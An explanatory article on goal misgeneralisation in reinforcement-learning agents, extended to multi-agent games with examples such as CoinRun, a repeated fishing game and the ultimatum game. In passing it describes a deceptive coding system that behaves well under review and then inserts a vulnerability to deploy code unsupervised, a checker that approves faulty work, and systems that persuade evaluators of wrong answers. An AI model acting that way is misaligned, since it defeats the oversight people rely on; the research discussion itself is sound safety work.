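# Goal misgeneralisation in multi-agent AI systems

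## What goal misgeneralisation is, and the game theory needed here

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained AI agent, in a new situation, competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the signal that trained it was correct. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, proposed the name, and two papers from 2022 brought it into use. Their examples came mostly from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. Most showed a single agent in a maze or a video game. A multi-agent system adds co-players, which are other agents, human or artificial, whose choices affect the outcome. Co-players respond, bargain, compete and copy, so a wrong goal in one agent can change what all of them do. Little published work covers goal misgeneralisation in multi-agent systems, so much of what we can say about it is inference from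 separate results on each subject.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agent reached it competently. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, without training the agent further. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

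Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude script that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points came from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and they recorded it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. In another replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed. These comparisons are better evidence than the drop in score, since they indicate that the coin had almost no influence on where the agent went.

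The reward was correct, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. But training never separated getting the coin from going right. Getting the coin was the intended goal, meaning what the designers wanted the agent to pursue and what the training signal rewarded. Going right was a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

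The two goals need not match perfectly during training. In another of their games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before it opened the last chest, though half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves.

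These demonstrations are early and small, and several were built to show the effect. More recent research tries to predict it. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each on over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Neighbouring failures

An agent can also do badly in a new situation because its skills give out. Shah and colleagues took an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order and flipped its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That is a capability failure. (The same agent, when its partner led it to the spheres in the wrong order, followed skilfully and lost reward all the way, which is goal misgeneralisation.)

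Misspecification is a fault in the reward or the instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing misspecification from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the bad behaviour with the original training reward. The score is high if the reward was misspecified and low if the system has misgeneralised.

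The test requires knowing what the training signal was, and outsiders often don't know this for language models. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice in response to a question about shoplifting. Shah and colleagues first interpreted this as possible goal misgeneralisation: the model had mostly seen innocent questions and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too, in which case the training signal was at fault. Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was correct.

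Deceptive alignment is narrower and more alarming than goal misgeneralisation, which can occur without deception, as it did in the CoinRun agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a system that pursues a long-term goal its developers do not want, knows that they do not want it, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. Its example is a coding system that has learned to get its code changes deployed instead of writing good code. The system behaves well under review, then uses additional permissions to insert a vulnerability that lets it deploy code unsupervised. The paper describes goal misgeneralisation as one contributor to this outcome, along with a flawed reward and the ability to plan.

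### The formal statement

Let R be the intended reward, R′ a proxy reward, and π the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Let V(π, R) stand for the total reward, measured by R, that the policy can expect to collect. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues, put into these symbols, the agent misgeneralises if some R′ exists such that:

- in training, V(π, R) and V(π, R′) are both close to the highest values any policy could reach;
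- in the new situations, V(π, R′) is still close to its highest value, but V(π, R) is far below its own.

In CoinRun, R rewards getting the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues also require that, in the new situation, the agent still has the capabilities needed for the intended goal. Otherwise it is a capability failure.

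In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals when exactly the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. They prove that training may return a policy that misgeneralises if the goals diverge sharply outside training and the training method could return any policy that is optimal in training. The proof does not establish how likely this is. Which goal an agent learns depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions before others.

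A distinguishing situation is one in which pursuing the proxy goal, R′, does badly by the intended goal, R. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a situation as distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is optimal for R′ falls more than C short of the best achievable under R. If every policy that is optimal for R′ is also optimal for R, the situation is not distinguishing, and training on it can never penalise pursuing the proxy goal.

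A little arithmetic shows why a few distinguishing situations may not be enough. Scale rewards to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that one training level in 100 distinguishes. A policy that chases the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on that level and nothing on the other 99, so on average it falls at most 0.01 short of the best policy. Real training rarely gets closer to the optimum than that. Now suppose that after training 90 levels in 100 distinguish, each by a margin of 0.5. The same policy can then lose 0.45 on average. Rarity makes misgeneralisation possible without making it certain, as the CoinRun agents that learned from 2% of levels demonstrate. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training objective, minimax regret, removes this possibility in the ideal case.)

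### Does "goal" only redescribe behaviour?

A sceptic can object that describing a system as having goals adds nothing. Saying that the CoinRun agent "has the goal of moving right" only repeats that it moves right. For any behaviour, one can also write down a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so every system perfectly pursues some goal and the word "goal" excludes nothing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a strong form of this position, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by probing a model's internal states.

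Part of the objection is mistaken, because the definition is behavioural. For Shah and colleagues, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Attributing a goal to a system also helps predict what it will do in new situations. Langosco and colleagues noticed that "go right" and "go to the end wall" fitted their agent's behaviour equally well, so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, as "go right" predicts. A summary of its past behaviour would not have covered walls of that kind.

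The complaint about made-to-measure rewards needs a different reply, and Langosco and colleagues take one from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues on telling agents from devices. An agent here is a system that heads for some goal, and a device is a fixed rule that turns what is in front of it into an action. Given a path τ through the environment, one computes how probable the path is under each hypothesis:

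- p(τ | agent) = the sum, over all candidate goals R, of p(τ | R) × prior(R)
- p(τ | device) = the sum, over all candidate rules d, of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the intended reward is low in the new environment and the paths are, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis. The candidate rewards and their prior probabilities are fixed beforehand, so a reward invented afterwards to fit the path doesn't count. Langosco and colleagues tested this measure on a 20-by-20 grid, where the main candidates were rewards for reaching a particular square, one for each accessible square, all equally likely. The probability of the agent hypothesis was 0.9999 for a path that ran straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths by rule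 to imitate each kind of failure, so the result validates the measure but provides little evidence about trained networks.

The reply leaves several problems open. Langosco and colleagues concede that choosing the candidate goals and their priors is hard, and that the calculations soon become intractable in large environments. A single system may also have more than one goal. In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall, but the part that chooses actions kept the agent running past them. Goals are even harder to infer in language models. An observer can assume that an animal is motivated by hunger or fear and work out what it believes, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that both the beliefs and the goals of a language model are uncertain. Good behaviour is also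 weak evidence of a good goal when a system with a different goal would benefit from behaving well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) expects this problem to grow with capability.

Another limit that Langosco and colleagues name is that multi-agent systems "do not naturally fit into the framework". They do not elaborate, but one reason is that we can't infer an agent's goal from its action without knowing what it expects others to do. An agent that turns down a fair bargain may want to hurt its co-player, or it may want a good deal and expect to be cheated. Describing these expectations takes some game theory.

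### Games, equilibria and repeated play

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, manage fishing boats for rival companies on the same lake. Every season, each agent either limits its catch or overfishes. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

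| | B restrains | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If B restrains, A gets 5 by overfishing and 3 by restraining. If B overfishes, A gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by restraining. Overfishing is therefore A's best response either way, and the same holds for B. When both overfish, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Yet each would get 3 if both restrained, which makes this game a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome 1, 1 is off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no player can gain unless another loses.

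In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, whatever one side gains the other loses. In the lake example, the two payoffs add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on what the agents do, so the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Games like this are called mixed-motive games. When training an agent for a two-player zero-sum game, a designer can largely ignore who the opponent will be, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent. Mixed-motive games do not offer this guarantee in general.

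So far the agents have met only once, in one-shot play, but repeating the game changes what is rational. Suppose that after each season there is a probability δ of another, and that both agents follow the same strategy: restrain until the other overfishes, then overfish in every later season. An agent that keeps to this strategy can expect a total of 3 / (1 − δ). An agent that breaks it at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later season, for an expected total of 5 + δ / (1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, the totals are 30 and 14. Keeping to the strategy is at least as good whenever δ is ½ or more, and restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, sustained by the threat of a punishment that never happens. The equilibrium path consists of the situations that arise when everyone follows their equilibrium strategy. Here it contains only seasons of mutual restraint, so the punishment is off the path.

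Real lakes also run out of fish, and a Markov game can model this by adding a state, such as the current stock. The next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions. After two seasons of overfishing, the stock is smaller and both agents have lower payoffs available. With only one agent, a Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, the usual model for a task like CoinRun.

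The formal definitions given earlier cover a single agent and need a small extension to apply to games. In a game, a policy's expected reward depends on the co-players' policies as well as on the environment, so "optimal for R" has to mean "a best response, measured by R, to the co-players actually present". A new co-player can therefore create a distinguishing situation even on a lake the agent knows perfectly well.

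### Bad joint outcomes with and without a wrong goal

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. It treats the alignment of individual agents as a separate problem, so its categories describe what went wrong between the agents but not whether any agent had a wrong goal.

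Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions that had them pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Each model did what its training data called for, so a wrong goal isn't needed to explain the failure. Goal misgeneralisation could cause a similar failure if a driving agent that had only ever seen traffic pull to the right learned the goal "get to the right" instead of "let the ambulance through". It might then pull to the right even when it could see that everyone else had gone left.

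Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier. The overfished lake is an example. Both agents there may be serving their own companies exactly as intended, so giving either one a more faithful goal would not prevent the overfishing. Shah and colleagues, in the 2025 DeepMind safety paper, class harms of this type as structural risks, which a change in one system's alignment would not have prevented. If the companies had instead agreed to share the catch and trained their agents to maximise the total, but one agent had learned to land more than its neighbour, the lake could end up just as empty, and a wrong goal would be part of the cause.

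Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually at a third party's expense. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two competing stations both used it, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite. Drivers paid more, but the software raised profits as its owners intended, so the case does not meet the definition of goal misgeneralisation. A checking agent that approves a colleague's faulty work might meet it. Suppose its trainers rewarded correct verdicts, but the colleague it checked in training almost never made a mistake. "Agree with the colleague" would then have earned nearly the same reward as "approve sound work", and the first piece of faulty work would be a distinguishing situation.

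## Why play during training does not reveal the goal

Langosco and colleagues could reveal the CoinRun agent's goal by moving the coin, because designers control where the coin is. In a game with several players, many of the situations that would distinguish one goal from another arise only if a player causes them, and competent players often have good reason not to. For example, if two agents always keep a bargain, their play never shows how either would act after the other broke it. Their play is consistent with every goal that would lead them to keep the bargain, and observing more of the same play doesn't rule out any of those goals.

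### Four goals behind the same cooperation

Suppose an agent trains on the repeated lake game, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, by self-play, meaning against copies of itself. Suppose also that every copy restrains until someone overfishes, then overfishes in every season after that, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. A copy that overfishes first gains 2 in that season but loses 2 in every later one, so it has no expected net gain if δ, the probability of another season, is at least ½. With δ at 0.9, as before, every copy restrains in every season, so the training record contains only restraint.

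Suppose also that the designers want each agent to maximise its own company's long-run payoff, and that they reward exactly that. At least three proxy goals would produce the same record. The table shows what an agent with each goal does in training and in two situations that training never included.

| Goal | In training | In a single season with no sequel | After the partner overfishes once by accident |
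|---|---|---|---|
| **Own long-run payoff (intended)** | Restrains | Overfishes | Restrains, if it expects the partner to keep the peace |
| **Joint payoff** | Restrains | Restrains | Restrains |
| **Copying the partner** | Restrains | Restrains, as at the start of every training game | Overfishes in the next season |
| **Own payoff, plus punishing defectors for its own sake** | Restrains | Overfishes | Overfishes for good |

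In a single season there are no later payoffs to protect, so an agent that wants only its own payoff overfishes. An agent that wants the highest joint payoff restrains whatever its partner does, because restraint raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner restrains and from 2 to 5 if the partner overfishes. The copying agent has no earlier move to copy, so in the table it is assumed to open as it always has.

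In the case of the accident, suppose that the partner will never overfish again if the agent forgives it, and will always overfish if the agent retaliates. The agent with the intended goal can expect 30 points if it forgives and 14 if it retaliates, so it forgives. A copying agent retaliates once. If its partner is also a copying agent, they take turns overfishing from then on, and each averages 2.5 points a season instead of 3. An agent that values punishment weighs its own loss against the partner's. Retaliating lowers the agent's total by 16 points, from 30 to 14, and the partner's by 21, from 30 to 9. The agent therefore retaliates if it values a point of harm to a defector at more than 16/21, or about 0.76, of a point of its own.

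A wrong goal doesn't always make the joint outcome worse. In the single season, two agents with the intended goal get 1 each, while two agents that had wrongly learned to maximise the joint payoff would get 3 each. One such agent facing a partner that overfishes would get 0. Whether a goal is wrong depends on what the designers wanted. If the companies had agreed to share the catch and rewarded the total, "own payoff" would be a proxy goal, and play during training would be no better at revealing it.

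### Punishments that training never uses

Let w be the value that the agent places on a point of harm to a defector. In training nobody defects, so the agent never has an occasion to act on w. It collects the same reward whether w is 0, 0.76 or 100. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, make this point with grim trigger as a toy example. If training settles on an equilibrium that grim trigger supports, nobody ever carries out the punishment, and so training does not select against excessive harshness. The same holds for any threat that works. The more reliably it keeps the peace, the less evidence training provides about what the agent would do if the peace failed. (Whether training actively favours spite, meaning a desire to frustrate others for its own sake, is a separate question that a later section takes up.)

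In real training, some copies will overfish, because learning algorithms try out actions at random, especially early on, and the others will respond. But self-play can then teach the wrong lesson. Under grim trigger, both players overfish after a breach, including the one that slipped. Each gets 1 a season, and a copy that tried restraint on its own would get 0. The reward therefore reinforces the endless punishment, although both copies would get 3 if they started afresh together. Training would correct the harshness only if some partners were ready to make peace, and only weakly if such partners were rare. Suppose that one training game in 1,000 contains a slip by such a partner. Needless retaliation loses 16 in that game, or 0.016 per game on average, out of a typical total of 30.

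Economists have long known that Nash equilibrium places few restrictions on behaviour off the equilibrium path. A textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives an odd example. Against a player that always defects, one best response is to defect until the other player has cooperated ten times, and then to cooperate for ever. The switch to cooperation doesn't lower the player's payoff, because the other player never cooperates and so never triggers it.

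Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement in 1965 to exclude irrational behaviour in parts of a game that play never reaches. He named it subgame perfection in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975). It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of showing restraint first and then copying the partner's last move, fails this requirement in the lake game. If both players use it and one slips, the other expects about 26.3 from retaliating, which starts the alternation, and 30 from ignoring the slip, so that player would do better not to carry out the threat to retaliate.

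Grim trigger is subgame perfect, because once both players are overfishing, neither gains by stopping alone. Subgame perfection excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out, but it allows threats far harsher than cooperation requires. Whether a strategy is subgame perfect also depends on the payoffs, and training on the equilibrium path does not ensure that an agent learns such a strategy. Even if we knew that the agents had reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium, we could not infer much about their payoffs. The folk theorem, which Rasmusen states in full, implies that almost any pattern of play can result from such an equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

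Beliefs can go uncorrected in the same way as goals. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes play in which everyone responds optimally to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct on the equilibrium path but may be wrong off it. Suppose that A and B would each forgive any amount of overfishing, but each believes that the other uses grim trigger. Both hold back, and nothing contradicts either belief. Yet this is not a Nash equilibrium, since A's expected payoff would be 50 instead of 30 if it overfished every season. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that such mistakes can persist even when the players see how each game ends.

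Whatever its goal, an agent may cooperate because it is mistaken about how its partner would respond. If A once overfished by accident and B did not retaliate, A might start overfishing regularly. That would be a bad outcome but not goal misgeneralisation, because A's goal would still be exactly the intended one. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine narrow the possible beliefs by assuming that players use information about one another's payoffs to predict responses to a deviation. For trained agents this approach is partly circular, because their real payoffs are their goals, which an observer is trying to find out.

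### The ultimatum game

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) uses the ultimatum game to show how a preference and a belief can produce identical behaviour. A proposer offers a responder a share s of a pot worth 1. If the responder accepts, it gets s and the proposer keeps the rest. If it refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money on offer would accept any share above zero, but in experiments people often reject splits they consider unfair. They may dislike unfair treatment in itself, or they may believe that a reputation for refusing bad offers will bring them better ones.

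The model treats any offer below 0.4 as unfair. F is how much the responder dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and I is how much it expects to gain in future by refusing one. When the offer is unfair:

- accepting is worth s − F;
- refusing is worth I.

The responder accepts if s is greater than F + I. If F + I = 0.2, the responder refuses offers below 0.2 and accepts those above it. Observing more games cannot reveal how much of the 0.2 is F and how much is I.

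The division between I and F matters once both players know that they will never deal with each other again and that the responder has no reputation to protect. The future gain I is then zero, so the responder accepts if s is greater than F. Suppose the proposer offers s = 0.10. If F = 0.15, accepting is worth 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the responder refuses. If F = 0.05, accepting is worth 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so it accepts.

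A proposer that guesses F wrong can lose the whole deal. Suppose it knows F is either 0.15 or 0.05. An offer just above 0.15 will be accepted either way and leaves the proposer almost 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves it almost 0.95, but will be accepted only if F is 0.05. The low offer has the higher expected payoff if the proposer is more than about 89% (0.85 / 0.95) confident that F is 0.05. In Clifton's example, the proposer starts out 90% confident that F is 0.05, but F is actually 0.15. It makes the low offer, the responder refuses, and both get nothing. Watching more of the earlier games would not have helped, because both hypotheses predict those games equally well.

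Clifton's example concerns what one agent believes about another. Applying it to a trained agent's goal is an extension that requires an assumption about what the designers wanted. Suppose they train a negotiating agent with partners it meets repeatedly, and correctly reward it for the money it earns in the long run. An agent with the intended goal would refuse low offers only to get better ones later, so F would be 0 and I would be 0.2. An agent with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 would earn just as much in training. But if it were then used for one-off deals, it would refuse an offer of 0.10, even though accepting would not reduce its later earnings.

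That refusal counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent understands that the deal is a one-off. An agent with F = 0 that mistakenly expected repeat business would also refuse the 0.10, but its error would be in its beliefs about the situation. We can't tell from a single refusal which explanation is right, but refusals by an agent that demonstrably knew there would be no further deals would be good evidence of a wrong goal.

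Clifton gives further reasons why an agent's goal is harder to infer in strategic settings. An agent's choice depends on its model of the other players, which may include their models of the agent, so more hypotheses could explain the same record of play. Agents may also hide what they want. For example, a responder that would accept a very low offer has a reason to act as if it would reject one.

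### Imitating play without imitating the responses to deviation

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about imitation that makes the contrast with single-agent tasks precise. In its setting, a mediator recommends actions to a group of agents, as a navigation app does to drivers, and learns from an expert's demonstrations. One measure of its success is the value gap, which is how much worse off the agents are than under the expert if they all follow the recommendations. Another is the regret gap, which is the mediator's regret minus the expert's. Regret is the most that any agent could gain by departing from its recommendations while the others follow theirs.

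The value gap is comparatively easy to close, because methods for imitating a single agent carry over and the gap shrinks as the imitation improves. But closing it completely guarantees almost nothing about regret. Tang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players share all rewards over H steps. The expert recommends action 1 to both players at the start, which leads to a route with no reward. If player 1 switches to action 2, the game enters a state that never appears in the expert's demonstrations. The expert would recommend action 3 to both players there, so player 1 would gain nothing by deviating. The learner recommends action 1 in that state, so player 1 can play action 2 again and reach a route that gives a reward of 1 per step. When both players follow the recommendations, the learner's play is identical to the expert's, but its regret is H − 2 and the expert's is 0.

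The result shows that hidden differences can be about as large as the game allows and that unlimited demonstrations would not reveal them. It does not show that these differences are harmful, because the deviation in this game benefits both players. Tang and colleagues also prove that the two gaps are equal when there is only one agent. No other agent can then push the learner off the expert's path, so matching the expert's value is enough to close both.

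Tang and colleagues can bound regret under additional assumptions. Their bounds require that no single deviation loses more than a fixed amount u. They also require either that the expert visits every state with probability at least β (full coverage), or that the learner can ask the expert what it would do after any deviation. If the average imitation error is ε, ordinary imitation with full coverage gives a regret gap of order εuH/β. With ε = 0.001, u = 1, H = 100 and β = 0.0001, this bound is of order 1,000. Rewards in the game lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 200 and the bound guarantees nothing. Tang and colleagues also designed two algorithms that remove the division by β, which reduces the bound to order 0.1. One reweights the demonstrations and still needs full coverage, and the other asks the expert what it would do. They have not implemented either algorithm.

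An equilibrium that rests on unused threats always violates the coverage assumption. Players that cooperate through grim trigger never visit a state in which someone has defected, so β is zero. Later work confirms how much depends on coverage. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) proves that for any method that learns only by watching, even one that knows the rules of the game completely, there is a game in which some player can still gain a fixed amount by deviating, however many demonstrations the method sees. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) constructs a game in which such methods fail even under a weaker form of coverage. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), even a learner that matches its demonstrations exactly gets a meaningful guarantee only if the demonstrations cover every state and the learner matches the actions in each.

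These theorems concern copied behaviour, whereas an agent trained on reward also learns from its own experiments. They still suggest that, for such an agent too, good results on the equilibrium path do not constrain what it does off that path. Unlike the learner in these proofs, developers can place a trained agent in a state that play never reached and watch what it does, provided they think of that state.

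### Recovering rewards from play

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from behaviour, the rewards that would explain it. In a game, the aim is to find payoffs under which the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) calls such payoffs an inverse Nash equilibrium, and usually a great many payoffs qualify.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. An observer who sees both always hunt stag learns only that neither would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. This leaves the other payoffs unconstrained. Stag could be the better choice whatever the partner does, or there could be another equilibrium in which one player hunts hare while the other hunts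 stag. Neither case matches the ordinary stag hunt, where both hunting hare is an equilibrium. Inverse learning is ambiguous for single agents too, but all of a single agent's optimal policies achieve the same return, whereas equilibria of the same game can have very different payoffs.

Noisy play is more informative, because players who sometimes choose the worse action show how much worse they think it is. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, the observer knows that the payoffs are symmetric, how often each player hunts stag and how noisily each one chooses. The observer can then work out that stag beats hare by about 3 against a stag hunter and that hare beats stag by about 1 against a hare hunter, but not the payoffs themselves. In general, the observer cannot work out even these differences, because a player's choices reflect only the average payoff of each action over whatever its partner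 tends to do.

In the lake game, two agents with different goals can overfish equally often. Suppose that the agents play single seasons and choose noisily, and that their partner restrains 90% of the time. An agent that wants only its own payoff gains 2 by overfishing when the partner restrains and 1 when the partner overfishes, an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. For an agent that likes to retaliate, suppose the same two gains are 1 and 10. Its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, which is also 1.9. If the two agents are equally noisy, they overfish equally often, and no amount of data from play with this partner can distinguish them. With a partner that restrains only half the time, the averages are 1.5 and 5.5, so the retaliating agent overfishes more often.

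Researchers can also narrow the possibilities with assumptions about the rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi show that noisy play identifies rewards up to a constant in zero-sum games if each reward is the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. That assumption rules out a taste for retaliation, because a player who wants to retaliate values an action differently depending on what the partner did. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which noisy play in competitive Markov games determines the reward, and otherwise constructs the set of rewards that fit. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) aims to recover both the players' rewards and their noisiness in zero-sum Markov games, assuming that long-run values depend linearly on known features. These zero-sum results don't cover mixed-motive games, in which retaliation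 and bargaining matter most.

Observers have a better chance of learning another player's goal when they can choose how to play. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader that commits to a policy and a follower that responds to it, such as rangers planning patrols against poachers. They prove that for any level of noise, there are games in which watching the follower respond to one fixed policy cannot guarantee the leader a good policy, even with unlimited data. When the leader varies its policy to draw out informative responses, its loss from not fully knowing the follower's reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. In simulated anti-poaching games, this method matched or beat the alternatives, or came close. The guarantee covers one-shot games between two players, with a known level of noise and a follower whose reward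 is linear in known features. Extending it to games that unfold over time, where grim trigger and reputations arise, remains an open problem.

In a repeated game, experimenting on a co-player can also lower later payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes a program called Adaptive Pavlov, which won a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament by identifying its opponent's strategy and then playing the best reply. Defecting in the first round would have let it tell a list of familiar strategies apart within three moves, but it would also have ended any chance of cooperating with grim trigger, which never cooperates again after an opponent defects. Its designer instead had it play tit-for-tat for six rounds. This avoided provoking cooperative opponents, but it could not distinguish between strategies that never defect first, so the program missed the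 chance to exploit opponents that would have cooperated regardless.

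## How strategic situations change after training

Goals that produce the same behaviour in training can produce different behaviour after deployment, because the strategic situation changes. An agent may meet new co-players, play a game once instead of repeatedly, or face different payoffs or more players. Its co-players may also adapt to what it does. Each change can expose different proxy goals.

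### New partners, horizons, payoffs and numbers

New co-players expose goals that earned high rewards only because of how the old ones behaved. Suppose an agent trains on the repeated lake game with partners that all play tit-for-tat. The intended goal is its own long-run payoff, but "keep the catch small" earns the same 30 points. If the agent then meets a partner that always overfishes, keeping the catch small earns 0 points a season, while overfishing would earn 1. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example. A player that always cooperates does well alongside tit-for-tat but can be exploited by a player that always defects. Tit-for-tat is much safer, because the best reply to it is to cooperate.

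As described earlier, moving an agent from repeated play to a single season exposes the goals of copying the partner and maximising the joint payoff. The opposite move exposes short-sightedness. In single-season training, maximising the current season's payoff is the same goal as maximising the long-run payoff. In repeated play against grim trigger, an agent that had learned to maximise the current season's payoff would overfish at once and collect 14 points instead of 30.

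A change in payoffs can reveal that an agent is trying to beat its neighbour. In a single season on the lake, an agent that wants a high payoff overfishes, and so does an agent that wants to finish ahead of its neighbour. If the government then fines every overfisher 3 points, overfishing alone pays 2 instead of 5, and when both overfish each gets −2. An agent that wants a high payoff now holds back whatever its neighbour does. The rivalrous agent still overfishes, because that puts it 2 points ahead of a neighbour that holds back and keeps it level with one that overfishes. It gets 2 points instead of 3 in the first case, and −2 instead of 0 in the second.

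Rare events become more common as the number of agents grows. If each agent accidentally overfishes in 1% of seasons, a lake with two agents has an accident in about 2% of seasons and a lake with ten has one in about 9.6%. A tendency to punish overfishing that was rarely triggered in training with two agents would therefore be triggered about five times as often with ten.

The number of opponents can also fall. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world while five scripted monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which each destroyed one monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned a reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had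 experienced a world without monsters and did not make this mistake.

### The sphere-following agent

A change of partner produced goal misgeneralisation in an experiment at DeepMind. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an agent that could learn from others in real time. They put it in simulated three-dimensional worlds with bumpy ground and obstacles, where it had to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order that differed from task to task. It got +1 for each sphere in the right order and −1 for each wrong one, and the first sphere always counted as right. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has a one in 12 chance of being right, with either direction allowed.

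An expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, disappearing from view for parts of the episode. The agent earned no reward for following the bot, but a secondary training objective had it predict the bot's position, which encouraged it to pay attention. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route after the bot had gone. In 1,000 test trials, every complete circuit it made in the right order went in the direction the bot had demonstrated.

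Bhoopchand and colleagues then had the bot mislead the agent. When the bot switched to a wrong order halfway through an episode, the agent kept following it. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order and then vanished, the agent repeated the wrong route by itself.

Shah and colleagues extended the test by pairing the agent with the expert, with a bot that acted at random, and with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The worlds were 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres, the partner stayed throughout, and each pairing ran with 100 random seeds. With the anti-expert, the agent did far worse than acting at random, which usually scores 0 or 1. An agent that follows the anti-expert perfectly gets +1 for the first sphere and −1 for every later one, so after 20 spheres its score is −18.

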